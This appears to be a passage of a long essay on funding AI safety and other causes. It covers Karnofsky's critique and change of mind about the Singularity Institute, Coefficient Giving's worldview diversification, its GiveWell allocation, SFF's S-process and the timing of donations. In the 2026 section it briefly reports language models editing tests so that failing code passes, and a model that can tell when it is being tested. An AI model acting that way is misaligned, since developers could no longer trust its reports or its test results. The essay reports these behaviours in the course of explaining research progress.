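Later events supported each of them on some points. Companies now turn language models into agents with a program much like Tallinn's master program. It prompts the model for the next step, carries out the answer and repeats. Companies began selling these agents while researchers were still finding faults in them, so Karnofsky had expected too much caution. But the decisive advances came from outside the institute's theory, as Karnofsky and Amodei had thought possible. Amodei had suggested that a company such as Google could change people's view of intelligent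 systems, and in 2017 Google researchers published the design that most language models use. Much of today's safety research studies trained neural networks rather than the formal theory the institute was developing.

### Success looks like nothing happening

A year after the call, Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell still wouldn't recommend the institute. He made three objections to its research:

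- Nobody could safely rely on a theory of Friendly AI that they had never tested. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone then switched on an all-powerful machine. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still publish faulty proofs of security after decades of practice.
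- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, which works out the best action and then takes it. Karnofsky thought that it could be a tool, which works out the best action and shows it to a person. A tool would be safer and would let people experiment before they built an agent.
- The institute's scenario required a sudden jump to superhuman AI and several other specific events. Karnofsky put the chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless above 90%.

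Tallinn had used the same kind of argument against Karnofsky, whose scenario also depended on several things happening together. Either man could make the other's forecast look unlikely by counting the conditions that had to be met for it to come true.

Karnofsky concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that any effect would be to increase the risk by encouraging people to build agents. The possibility of harm makes such grants much harder to judge. Suppose a grant has a 6% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million, a 4% chance of raising it by the same amount, and otherwise no effect. On average it lowers the risk by one in 50 million. If the two chances are swapped, it raises the risk by one in 50 million, and the donor would do better not to give. Choosing between these two estimates takes technical judgment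 that most donors lack.

Karnofsky's more general worry was the lack of feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust. He thought that complex plans usually fail without them. Research on extinction can't get this kind of feedback on its final aim. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% a year and a research programme halves it. The chance of surviving the next ten years then rises from about 90% to about 95%. Nobody could evaluate the grant after an extinction, and if humanity survived, the donor would learn almost nothing about whether the programme worked, because survival was very likely anyway.

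Since he couldn't measure results, Karnofsky judged the organisation instead. He found few publications and few goals more specific than designing a new website. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the institute, but Karnofsky had found no public statement from either endorsing its specific arguments, and both seemed to disagree with them. He also thought that its staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational without good evidence. Someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, and he hadn't seen a satisfactory public explanation.

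A theft is evidence of problems with hiring and bookkeeping, but not of whether AI is dangerous. Donors can assess accounts and websites much more easily than decision theory, so they may give too much weight to what they can check. Still, Karnofsky had a good reason to look at competence, because the institute wanted donors to trust it with a task nobody had attempted and it had no record of success at easier ones.

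Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, read a draft and generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute hadn't clearly answered. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour, but still thought that withholding money would help its mission more than giving, partly because it would encourage the institute to improve.

Some donors wanted to support the institute because they knew of no other group working on the problem. Karnofsky didn't accept this as a reason to give. He suggested putting money into a donor-advised fund with "existential risk" in its name and waiting for better organisations. New research groups might take such a fund as a sign that money would be available, but they can't hire anyone until a donor pays. If every donor had waited, the better organisations might never have started.

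### What the experts' silence meant

By 2016 Karnofsky had become an advocate of work on AI risk. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises his reasons, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives more detail. The most important change concerned the lack of support from AI researchers. In 2012 he had assumed that every important subject had a community of experts, and that if these experts ignored the institute, they probably had strong arguments against it that they hadn't bothered to publish. He had guessed that the distinction between tools and agents was one of these arguments.

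How much this evidence should count depends on what the experts would have done if the institute had been right. Suppose a donor starts by giving the institute's argument a 50% chance of being sound. If researchers would very probably speak up for a sound argument, the chance of silence might be 20% when the argument is sound and 90% when it is not. Silence then lowers the donor's estimate from 50% to about 18%. But if researchers are too busy to consider the question, the chance of silence is 90% either way, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

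Karnofsky shifted from the first of these views towards the second after GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013. He met more people who worked on AI and learned that many of their colleagues didn't have any particular counterargument to the institute, but weren't interested in its questions or avoided them for fear of looking unserious. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, found its message much like the institute's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it received a good deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that getting AI systems to share human values was a problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher make the argument he had made about tools and agents, and friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

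Reports from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 finished changing Karnofsky's mind. He decided that no academic field contained the relevant experts. The problem combined technical and social questions and wasn't urgent for any branch of computer science, so nobody had made it their job to work on it. He knew of no one who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

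This discovery removed an objection to funding research on AI risk, but it didn't show that any particular research would work. Karnofsky acknowledged that the conference's open letter was too broad to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He also had technical reasons, independent of anyone's reputation, to give less weight to the second objection in his 2012 critique. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. Progress in deep learning suggested that people might be unable to see how an AI system reached its conclusions.

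Karnofsky also changed his mind about feedback. His staff had reviewed 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and more of them were impressive than he had expected. Many seemed to have come from donors who reasoned their way to a plan and carried it out much as they had first imagined, with little feedback. A list of successes leaves out the donors who reasoned just as carefully and failed. Karnofsky allowed for that but thought the largest foundations had succeeded too often for it to be luck. He still believed that feedback was valuable and that many effective altruists paid too little attention to it.

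A donor who accepts that the field has no neutral experts must choose between two groups with a stake in the answer. People who have spent years on existential risk usually believe that it is serious and often need grants. People who build AI understand the technology better, but any finding that it is dangerous would count against their work. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that in early 2016 Karnofsky's team requested conversations with 35 AI researchers, making a special effort to include sceptics, and had held 25 by the time of writing. Most of the researchers hadn't thought much about the risks but seemed generally supportive.

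These conversations were weaker evidence than they sound. A few prominent researchers whom the team expected to be very sceptical declined to talk, and those who did talk knew that the person questioning them had a large budget for research. Karnofsky worried that his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views. One of his housemates, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Bostrom's institute. Karnofsky thought that his social circle had influenced him, but only a little.

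Fear of ridicule makes this problem worse. Researchers who privately find an argument plausible keep quiet because supporting it would look odd. Donors take their silence as a sign that the argument is weak, so the cause still looks odd. In his early years at GiveWell, Karnofsky tried such arguments on friends, who generally found them crazy in a way that was hard to refute. Even in 2018, Tallinn thought mass unemployment was the strangest effect of AI that people could discuss in respectable company. He had begun to describe AI as an environmental risk instead, saying that humans would die within minutes if the temperature changed by a hundred degrees and that an AI would have no reason of its own to keep the planet habitable.

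### Money with too few places to go

Even after Karnofsky was convinced, the research was still hard to fund. He reported in 2016 that the field offered few grants that were ready to make, and that his organisation was limited more by senior staff time than by money. Its staff would have to find researchers, learn which technical problems mattered and help build a field before they could spend large sums. It had joined a round of research grants in 2015 only because a panel of experts, rather than its own staff, chose the recipients.

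Karnofsky also saw several ways a donor could do harm. A donor who publicised the risks might prompt exaggerated news stories, which could lead governments to regulate too early. AI researchers who opposed such regulation might then turn against anyone who discussed the risks. He believed that publicity had already done some of this damage. People paid by a donor to study the misuse of AI would also have a reason to draw as much attention to it as possible.

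American tax law creates a further difficulty for a field with few donors. Most US charities that depend on donations must pass a public support test to keep their status as public charities. Over a five-year period, at least a third of a charity's support normally has to come from the general public, governments or other public charities. One person's gifts count in full toward total support, but they count as public support only up to 2% of that total.

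Suppose a charity receives $2 million over five years from 100 people who give $20,000 each, and $8 million from one rich donor. It can count all the small gifts as public support, but only $200,000 of the large one. Its public support is $2.2 million, or 22% of the $10 million total, which is less than the third it needs. If the rich donor gave $4.38 million instead, the charity would just reach a third. Each further dollar from small donors would then let the rich donor give about $2.19 more.

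A charity that fails the public support test may become a private foundation, with more rules to follow and less generous tax deductions for its donors. Thiel's gift wouldn't have caused this by itself, because one person can supply up to about 69% of a charity's money if everyone else gives small amounts. Tallinn came closer to the problem in 2018 with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports existential-risk researchers and was helping him organise his giving. He said he couldn't easily give it more because his share of its funding would become too large, and that it would help if others gave too. He didn't mention the tax rule, and may also have wanted the charity to depend on him less.

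Charities and donors have some ways around the limit. A charity with at least 10% public support can keep its status if it shows in other ways that it serves the public and seeks its support, so the charity in the example might still qualify. Money that a donor recommends from a donor-advised fund usually counts as support from the public charity that holds the account. Research groups can also work inside a university, which doesn't have to pass the test. These arrangements satisfy the law, but a group that depends on one large donor may still have to close if that donor loses interest.

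### What had changed by 2026

Researchers can now study some of these risks in working systems, which provides part of the feedback that Karnofsky found lacking in 2012. In 2016 he described a system that learns to maximise a score and then tampers with the sensor that reports it. He warned that the system might do this only once it was very capable, so it could pass earlier tests and still be dangerous. Developers now see a mild version of this problem when they ask a language model to fix a program that fails its tests, and the model sometimes changes the tests instead. Researchers can count how often this happens, change the training and count again, and donors can ask to see the results.

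Donors can judge much better than in 2011 whether an AI safety team does competent experiments, but they still have to guess how much those experiments matter, because nobody knows how to convert the results into a change in the risk of extinction. For example, a method that stops today's models from cheating may fail on a model that can tell when researchers are testing it.

Organisations can also use far more money than before. The $160 million that Coefficient Giving has granted to Resolution is more than 300 times what the Singularity Institute spent in a year. But suitable people still seem to be scarce. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from when Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for AI governance work in six areas, including law, company policy and international agreements. It also listed several calls for projects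 to bring more people into work on AI risk or to help those already doing it. A funder has little reason to pay for recruitment if it already has as many good applicants as it can support. But for another call, Open Philanthropy accepted late applications and set a high bar for them, so a shortage of proposals probably wasn't the main constraint there.

Supporting AI safety now does little harm to a donor's reputation. Academics publish on it, and the heads of AI companies publicly discuss the risk of catastrophe. Experts are also easier to find, though many of those who know the most advanced systems best work for the companies that build them. Amodei, who in 2011 doubted whether the institute's concepts would apply to real AI, now runs one of those companies.

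One example supports the institute's fear that safety research could speed up AI. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. They saw it partly as a step towards systems that do what people want. Companies later used versions of it to turn language models into chatbots that millions of people found useful, which attracted a great deal of investment in more powerful AI. A donor who had paid for the 2017 research could point to a tool that every major developer adopted, but could not tell whether it had raised or lowered the risk of a catastrophe.

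## How funders divide a budget between causes

Donors have to decide how much to spend on reducing extinction risk and how much on mosquito nets, even when they can't tell whether a grant made extinction more or less likely. Coefficient Giving divides its money between several moral outlooks and looks for the best grants within each. SFF asks a dozen people to value every applicant, then uses software to turn their valuations into grants.

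### How Coefficient Giving chose its causes

Cari Tuna left her job as a newspaper reporter to manage the couple's giving. Some foundations advised her to think about causes that touched her heart, according to a 2018 profile in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, but she wanted to do as much good as she could, whatever the cause. In 2011 she and Moskovitz started a joint project with GiveWell to look beyond proven health charities. The project became Open Philanthropy in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*.

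Coefficient Giving mostly recommends how to spend other people's money. Its *Who We Are* describes it as outsourced staff for its largest funder, the couple's foundation Good Ventures. The 2018 profile counted seven legal entities in which Tuna played a key role, including a company that researched grants, a private foundation, a donor-advised fund and a fund for political advocacy. Outsiders can't trace a grant from the donor-advised fund back to the couple.

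Tuna, Karnofsky and their colleague Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, ranked possible causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little attention others give it, and whether a funder could make progress on it. Climate change ranked low because other foundations had already spent billions on it and Karnofsky thought sufficient cuts in emissions would be very hard to achieve. Farm animals ranked high because the animal protection movement was spending no more than $25 million a year on them. They chose AI and biosecurity from a list of possible disasters that included geomagnetic storms, famine and nuclear war. But they couldn't use these criteria to decide how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a child's death.

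### Outlooks with no common scale

Karnofsky proposed a solution for Open Philanthropy in 2016, which he called worldview diversification. A worldview is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. It combines beliefs about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty, which are hard to separate. Someone who prefers funding bed nets to funding AI safety research may doubt that the research works, think that people not yet born don't count morally, or distrust any estimate that nobody can test.

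Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists the four that now guide its work:

- Global health and wellbeing, which favours measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people.
- Global catastrophic risk, which tries to prevent unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
- Scientific and technological progress, which looks for improvements that build on one another.
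- An animal-inclusive worldview, which extends moral concern beyond humans.

Karnofsky compared spending on hens and people to show how much can depend on one moral assumption. GiveWell estimated in 2016 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to get companies to stop using eggs from caged hens spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen then lives two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life, or one year for a cent.

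If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. If the person's year matters 100 times as much, the campaigns are still 100 times better, but if hens don't matter, the campaigns do no good. The two are about equal only if a person's year is worth roughly 10,000 hen years, and few people would happen to choose that ratio. Karnofsky thought that comparisons with catastrophic risk probably worked the same way, though they were much harder to quantify.

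### Why not back the best guess?

Karnofsky had several reasons to divide a budget between causes, although he accepted that philanthropists should be willing to make bets that will probably fail. The argument against dividing it is that if one cause is probably thousands of times better than the rest, splitting the budget looks wasteful. Investors diversify because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. A foundation whose grants all fail doesn't go bankrupt in the same way, so it can maximize expected value. By that standard, a cause that would be 10,000 times better if its worldview were right should get the money even if the worldview has only a 1% chance of being right.

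One reason for dividing a budget between causes was that each cause runs short of good projects. Karnofsky guessed that, at the scale he was considering, ten times as much money for AI safety or farm animals would do only about twice as much good. Suppose $10 million does one unit of good if spent on any one of nine worldviews, and five units if spent on a tenth. A funder with $100 million would do 10 units of good by spending it all on the tenth, and 14 by giving $10 million to each. On these assumptions, spreading the money is better unless the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

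Karnofsky said this argument holds only if the worldviews have reasonably similar expected value. He thought they did, partly because he distrusted calculations with enormous payoffs. A donor who expects 100 trillion future people and counts them equally will think one worldview is far more than nine times better than the other, so the argument gives her no reason to fund nets.

His guess about returns also reflects the state of the field in 2016, when he thought tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI safety. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving expects over $1 billion of AI commitments in 2026 and describes more promising projects than people to work on them. Returns may therefore now start to fall only at much higher spending.

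Coefficient Giving now divides its budget mainly because it thinks worldviews may be incommensurable. Someone who values bonds between living people and someone who adds up welfare over millions of years disagree about what kind of thing matters, so there may be no common measure for comparing their causes. If so, dividing the money doesn't give up a larger total, because the different kinds of good can't be added together. Coefficient Giving generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview overall. It concedes that this won't maximize impact by any single standard and that the premise of incommensurability is controversial.

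Even if a funder finds two worldviews equally credible, an even split may not make sense, because one cause may run out of good projects after $50 million while the other could use $1 billion. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula, but its staff still have to decide when to move money from one worldview to another. Each decision implies a rough exchange rate between the two, even if the staff don't believe a correct one exists.

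A funder with separate budgets can also miss projects that several worldviews value. Suppose a $10 million pandemic programme would do 60% as much good as the managers of the health and catastrophic-risk budgets each require for that price. Both would reject it. But if they split the cost equally, each would pay $5 million for $6 million worth of good by their own standard. A funder that divides its budget therefore needs its managers to bargain with one another.

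Karnofsky also argued from fairness between people with different values. He imagined them agreeing how to use their wealth before they knew who would be rich. They might agree that anyone who became very rich would also support the others' causes, up to the point where returns fell sharply. Based on his guess about returns, the rich person would do at most 50% less good by her own standard, while the others' causes would gain far more. But hens and unborn people can't take part in the agreement, so their interests count only if someone who does take part cares about them.

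The practical reasons for splitting a budget are easier to accept. An organisation with staff in several fields can expand quickly in one of them if it changes its mind, as Karnofsky had just done about AI. It can also advise donors who don't share its best guess. None of this obliges a small donor to diversify. A gift of $10,000 barely changes how much good the next dollar does in bed nets or AI research, and Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for small donors to choose one area.

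### Where the money goes

Figures for Coefficient Giving's total giving since 2014 range from $4 billion to $8 billion, mostly because they come from different dates. It had directed nearly $1 billion by late 2019 and over $4 billion by mid-2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) gave the mid-2025 figure when it announced its new name in November, and Coefficient Giving's *Partner With Us* still gave that figure in January 2026. Reports from March 2026 that imply about $4 billion therefore probably repeated an old number.

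The organisation's website listed total giving of over $5 billion in June 2026 and over $7 billion in late August. By mid-November, its press page and the report carried by KSL both listed over $8 billion. The rise is large but plausible, since Berger (2026) put giving in 2025 alone at over $1 billion in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, and the commitments for 2026 are much bigger. The total jumped just after a large commitment to GiveWell in July, which suggests that it includes money promised but not yet paid.

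| Cause | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: technical safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | $87 million | — | $1 billion |

These rows leave out farm animals, scientific research, lead poisoning and economic growth, which also receive money. The dash marks a missing figure. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Eric Dalva's Quick takes*, the organisation used to publish a yearly overview but now shows only selected grants on its funds' pages. AI received at most 35% of the 2025 total and biosecurity at most 7%. In 2018, Karnofsky expected more than half of grants in the near term to go to long-term work such as preventing catastrophes.

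The split depends partly on what outside donors want to fund, as well as on what the organisation's leaders think best. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) raised or directed in 2024, and over $200 million in 2025. Many of them chose a cause first. For example, the Gates Foundation and others joined a fund against lead poisoning. Coefficient Giving has since become more worried about AI, but it can't move their money to that cause.

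### A billion dollars for GiveWell

Coefficient Giving compares grants within a worldview on one scale, as its commitment to GiveWell shows. In December 2025 it set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, a little over 10% of its planned giving for the year. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) announced the increase in July.

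Each organisation has a bar, the least good per dollar that it will accept from a grant. If GiveWell's bar is higher than Coefficient Giving's, moving a dollar from Coefficient Giving's weakest grants to GiveWell does more good. Coefficient Giving therefore tries to give GiveWell enough money to make the two bars equal.

The bars use different units, so staff have to convert them. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how researchers at Coefficient Giving and GiveWell assessed samples of each other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, which mostly pay for well-tested services. For Coefficient Giving's grants, many of which fund policy and research, Coefficient Giving's estimates were about three times as high as GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving gave both sets of estimates equal weight and raised its conversion factor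 from 1.18 to 1.6. It had also learned that health improvements, which it values more highly than GiveWell does, made up 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's programmes, rather than the 50% it had assumed. Together these changes raised its estimate of the value of GiveWell's recommendations by 44%.

In July Coefficient Giving halved its bar for global health. A health grant must now save a year of healthy life for every $100 spent, where previously it had to save one for about every $50. Coefficient Giving calculates that the new bar equals 4.5 times the benchmark GiveWell uses to compare programmes. GiveWell's bar was 6 times the benchmark, down from 8 earlier in the year. On these numbers, GiveWell's weakest grants were a third better than Coefficient Giving's, which was a reason for Coefficient Giving to send GiveWell more money. But the conversion between the two organisations' measures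 changed by 44% in two years, so it is too unstable to reliably establish a difference of a third.

GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) gives some idea of how quickly GiveWell can use the money. It committed $418 million to grants in 2025, has doubled its research team to 79 people in two years, and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion of grants in 2026. Lowering its funding bar may allow about $90 million of grants it would otherwise have turned down. Part of the new money went into Coefficient Giving's largest grant to date, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, made with GiveWell. Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off surge when it announced it in July.

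The two people who explained these decisions disagree about whether diversification played a part. Berger sees some extra value in backing GiveWell's safer grants alongside his organisation's riskier ones. Otis Reid, who runs the global health and wellbeing work, thinks comparing the bars covers everything that matters.

### How the S-process works

SFF uses the S-process, short for simulation process, to recommend grants for Tallinn to make. Evaluators, called recommenders, draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. Software calculates the grants from all these curves.

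For example, an evaluator named Ana might have $3 million to divide between two projects, X and Y. She thinks the first dollar given to X is worth 10 units, and that the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $2 million. For Y, she thinks the value starts at 6 units and falls in a straight line to zero at $3 million. If X has received x million dollars and Y has received y million, the next dollar is worth 10 − 5x units at X and 6 − 2y units at Y.

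The first $800,000 goes to X, because until then each further dollar is worth more there than at Y. After that both projects receive money, at rates that keep their marginal values equal. The $3 million runs out when

10 − 5x = 6 − 2y, with x + y = 3

which gives X about $1.43 million and Y about $1.57 million. The last dollar is worth 2.86 units at either project, so Ana can't improve the result by moving money. Y gets slightly more than X although its first dollar is worth much less, because its value falls more slowly.

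A second evaluator, Ben, agrees with Ana about X and Y but disagrees with her about a third project, Z. Ana thinks Z is worthless, while Ben thinks its first dollar is worth 5 units and that the value of additional dollars falls to zero at $1 million. If a committee averaged their curves, Z's first dollar would be worth 2.5 units. That is less than the 2.86 units that the last dollar produces at X and Y, so Z would get nothing.

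Suppose that Tallinn instead trusts the two equally and gives each $1.5 million. They take turns spending small amounts, and each can see what the other has already given. X and Y absorb the first half of the money, until another dollar at either is worth 5 units. Ben then starts to fund Z as well. They finish with $1.33 million each for X and Y and about $333,000 for Z. (SFF's real procedure is more complicated, because it simulates many ways of delegating the money and lets Tallinn adjust the results.)

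So one enthusiast is enough to get a project funded, provided that Tallinn defers to that person. This suits a field in which experts disagree and unusual ideas may turn out well, but it also makes some mistakes more likely. If Ana thought Z was dangerous rather than useless, the result in this example would be the same unless she changed Ben's or Tallinn's mind. Evaluators do discuss the applicants and revise their curves during the round.

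Delegation also keeps evaluators from gaining influence by using larger numbers. If Ben doubled all his numbers, he would spend his own share as before, because only the ratios between his curves matter. A plain average would give his opinions twice as much weight, and Z would get $100,000 from it. SFF includes an average as an additional simulated evaluator, but first adjusts the curves so that every real evaluator has equal influence.

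### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million of recommendations, well above the $10 million to $20 million SFF had estimated. Twelve people evaluated applicants, six in a Main Track and three each in specialised tracks for fairness and freedom. About 86% of the recommended money was for work on AI and 7% for biology, though some recipients do several kinds of work, so these shares are approximate. SecureBio and its SecureDNA project received $2.25 million, most of the money for biology. SFF's 2026 round was almost the same size, at $34.1 million by Manifund's count.

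| Evaluators | Number | Estimated beforehand | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |
| Simulated average | — | — | $3.58 million |

Freedom evaluators directed an average of about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million for Main evaluators and $600,000 for Fairness evaluators. Since Tallinn's curves help determine how much money an evaluator directs, he probably placed a high value on deferring to at least one person in the Freedom Track. The Freedom evaluators' total doesn't measure his interest in freedom as a cause, because evaluators often funded applicants from outside their own track, and applications that mentioned freedom received only $11.82 million in total.

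MIRI, the institute that Karnofsky once declined to recommend, looks like project Z. The Freedom Track recommended $1.561 million for it and the Main Track $46,000, while the Fairness Track and the simulated average recommended nothing. FAR AI, another research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated average. The comparison is suggestive, but the average may have given MIRI nothing because other evaluators had already provided enough. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were two of the six Main Track evaluators, so that track's small figure may reflect a conflict of interest more than a low opinion.

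SFF had already paid out about $6 million of the total as speculation grants, which it awards to some applicants who can't wait for the evaluators to finish. In a few cases the early grant was larger than the final recommendation, which added $590,000 to what SFF expected to distribute.

The 2025 round also introduced matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises to add a set amount for each dollar a group raises elsewhere, up to a limit. Tallinn pledged MIRI up to $1.392 million. To claim it all, MIRI would have to raise the same sum from other donors if the match were one to one, or $464,000 if Tallinn paid three dollars for each outside dollar. Pledges made up $9.71 million of the round, or 28%, so the groups could be sure of only about $24.6 million.

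Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chose whether to accept a matching pledge in place of some or all of an ordinary grant. Those who did got a higher evaluation, because the software counted the good that the outside money would do. SFF hoped to encourage other donors and make groups less dependent on its own process. How much a pledge adds depends on where the outside money comes from. If a donor moves her usual gift from one AI safety group to another to claim the match, the field gains no new money. The rule also favours groups that are good at raising money, which aren't necessarily those that do the best research.

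### Present and future people under each method

Coefficient Giving reserves money for global health however large the estimated benefits to future people become. This mainly prevents any one worldview from receiving the whole budget, and the shares can still change. GiveWell's part of the 2026 budget grew from $175 million to $1 billion in seven months, and AI commitments roughly tripled in a year.

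The boundary between its worldviews also doesn't separate present people from future ones, because a catastrophe within a few years would mostly kill people alive today. The $1 billion for AI in 2026 therefore doesn't show how much Moskovitz and Tuna value people not yet born.

Tallinn makes most of this choice before SFF's evaluators start. None of the listed recipients is a global health charity, so an evaluator who thought mosquito nets were the best use of the money couldn't recommend them. A few grants still seem meant for people alive now, including $170,000 (all from the Fairness Track) for a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University and $220,000 for a project to extend human life.

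Tallinn could use the same software to divide money between present and future people. He would only need to add a malaria expert and draw a curve for how much to defer to her. That curve would determine how much money went to bed nets, just as Coefficient Giving's judgment of credibility does, and he would have to decide its shape without the software's help.

Both funders let individuals back projects that a committee might reject. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant for AI safety or biosecurity now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. It approved a $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. If Coefficient Giving's leaders lost confidence in AI safety, they could move Good Ventures' money to global health, whereas an SFF evaluator who did so could only draw lower curves for all the AI applicants.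 If nearly every applicant worked on AI, the same groups would still get about the same amounts from her, unless Tallinn chose to defer to her less.

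## When to give the money away

A funder who has divided a budget between causes still has to decide how much of the fortune to spend this year. That decision is separate from the choice of whom to help, since a donor could invest the money and buy mosquito nets in 2050 for children alive then.

### A rule for waiting one year

To decide whether to hold on to a dollar for one more year, a donor needs three estimates:

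- i is the return on the investment after inflation.
- h is the chance that the donor loses the money, that someone diverts it to another purpose, or that it becomes useless.
- k is the fall over the year in how much good a dollar does.

An invested dollar grows to 1 + i, is still there to give with probability 1 − h, and then does 1 − k times as much good as a dollar does today. The donor should therefore wait if

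(1 + i)(1 − h)(1 − k) > 1

Suppose i is 5% and h is 3%. If a dollar will do as much good next year as this year, k is zero and the product is 1.019, so the donor should wait. If k is 4%, the product is 0.978 and the donor should give now. Giving now and waiting do equal good when k is about 1.8%. Few donors can estimate k that precisely, so the rule is more useful for understanding what the decision depends on than for making it.

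MacAskill reports in *When should an effective altruist donate?* that American shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation over the past century, though he expects less in future. He guesses that k is positive, because the best opportunities to help disappear as the world gets richer. Eradicating smallpox cost $1.6 billion in today's money and saved at least 60 million lives, or about $27 a life, while he estimates that saving a life with mosquito nets costs $3,500. But new technology can also create opportunities. If scientists could wipe out malaria by safely spreading a gene through wild mosquitoes, donors who had saved their money might do far more good than those who had bought nets.

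MacAskill thinks the investment return may be the least important factor in deciding when to give, although people discuss it most because they can measure it. Investing at 5% for thirty years multiplies a fortune by 4.3. But a donor who funds life-saving programmes in the United States, where the government spends about $7 million to save one more life, could multiply her results by 2,000 by learning about malaria nets and funding them instead. A donor who can hire researchers now has less reason to wait for better knowledge.

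The rule covers only the next year, which can mislead a donor who is waiting for an unusually good opportunity. In MacAskill's example, the best opportunity today does one unit of good. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new one appears that does two units, and otherwise the best opportunity gets 20% worse. Waiting one year does 0.92 units of good on average, so it is worse than giving now. But the new opportunity has a 52% chance of appearing within seven years, and that chance alone yields 1.04 units on average. A donor who can wait that long should do so, even though the opportunities are getting worse on average.

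Donors can also spend part of their fortune each year. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* calculates the best share to spend using a formula that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey. In the simplest case, each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good. The best share then equals the donor's discount rate, the yearly rate at which she counts later results for less. If that rate is roughly h plus k, the donor in the first example should spend about 3% of her fortune a year and the donor in the second about 7%. The investment return doesn't affect the best share in this case, because a higher return makes waiting more rewarding but also makes later budgets larger, so each later dollar does less.

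### Patient philanthropy

Patient philanthropy means investing money for decades or centuries before giving it away. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) present the case for it in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…*, an interview with Philip Trammell, an economics researcher at Oxford.

Trammell's first reason for waiting to give is compound growth. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $130,000 in 100 years and $17 million in 200. Later trustees will also know more. A donor 200 years ago couldn't have chosen mosquito nets, because nobody yet knew what caused malaria. Finally, history may go on for a very long time, so it would be a coincidence if money could do the most good right now.

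Trammell argues that markets reward patience because most people don't care much about what happens after they die. In his example, a 100-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land. Someone who buys the land and sells such a lease therefore pays about 10% of the land's price, on balance, to have full use of it once the lease ends.

A war, revolution or financial collapse could destroy the fund before anyone spends it. Trustees might serve their own interests, or loyally carry out instructions that later generations recognise as wrong. Humanity might die out first, or become so rich that gifts achieve little. If these risks add up to a 3% chance of failure each year, the fund has about a 5% chance of lasting a century. Its expected value still grows about sixfold, because a fund that survives is more than 130 times as large. But if the good done per dollar also falls by 2% a year,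 the donor would do slightly more good by giving everything away today.

Another objection is that gifts earn returns too. Studies that MacAskill cites put the yearly return on cash given to poor families at 30% to 39%, far more than shares earn. He answers that families won't keep reinvesting their gains at such rates, and that the benefits spread out until they grow only as fast as the world economy, about 2% a year. He therefore treats the high early returns as a fixed bonus that a gift produces whether it is made now or later.

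Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines a donor who gives $10 billion in cash to poor people through the charity GiveDirectly. If the recipients invested it all in a global share fund that earned 7% a year, it would be worth about $8.7 trillion in 2126. They could therefore be patient themselves, but most would probably rather have food or a better roof now, and a donor who invests the money instead overrules them. A patient donor could reply that she also wants to help people who haven't been born, and that today's recipients have no particular reason to save for them.

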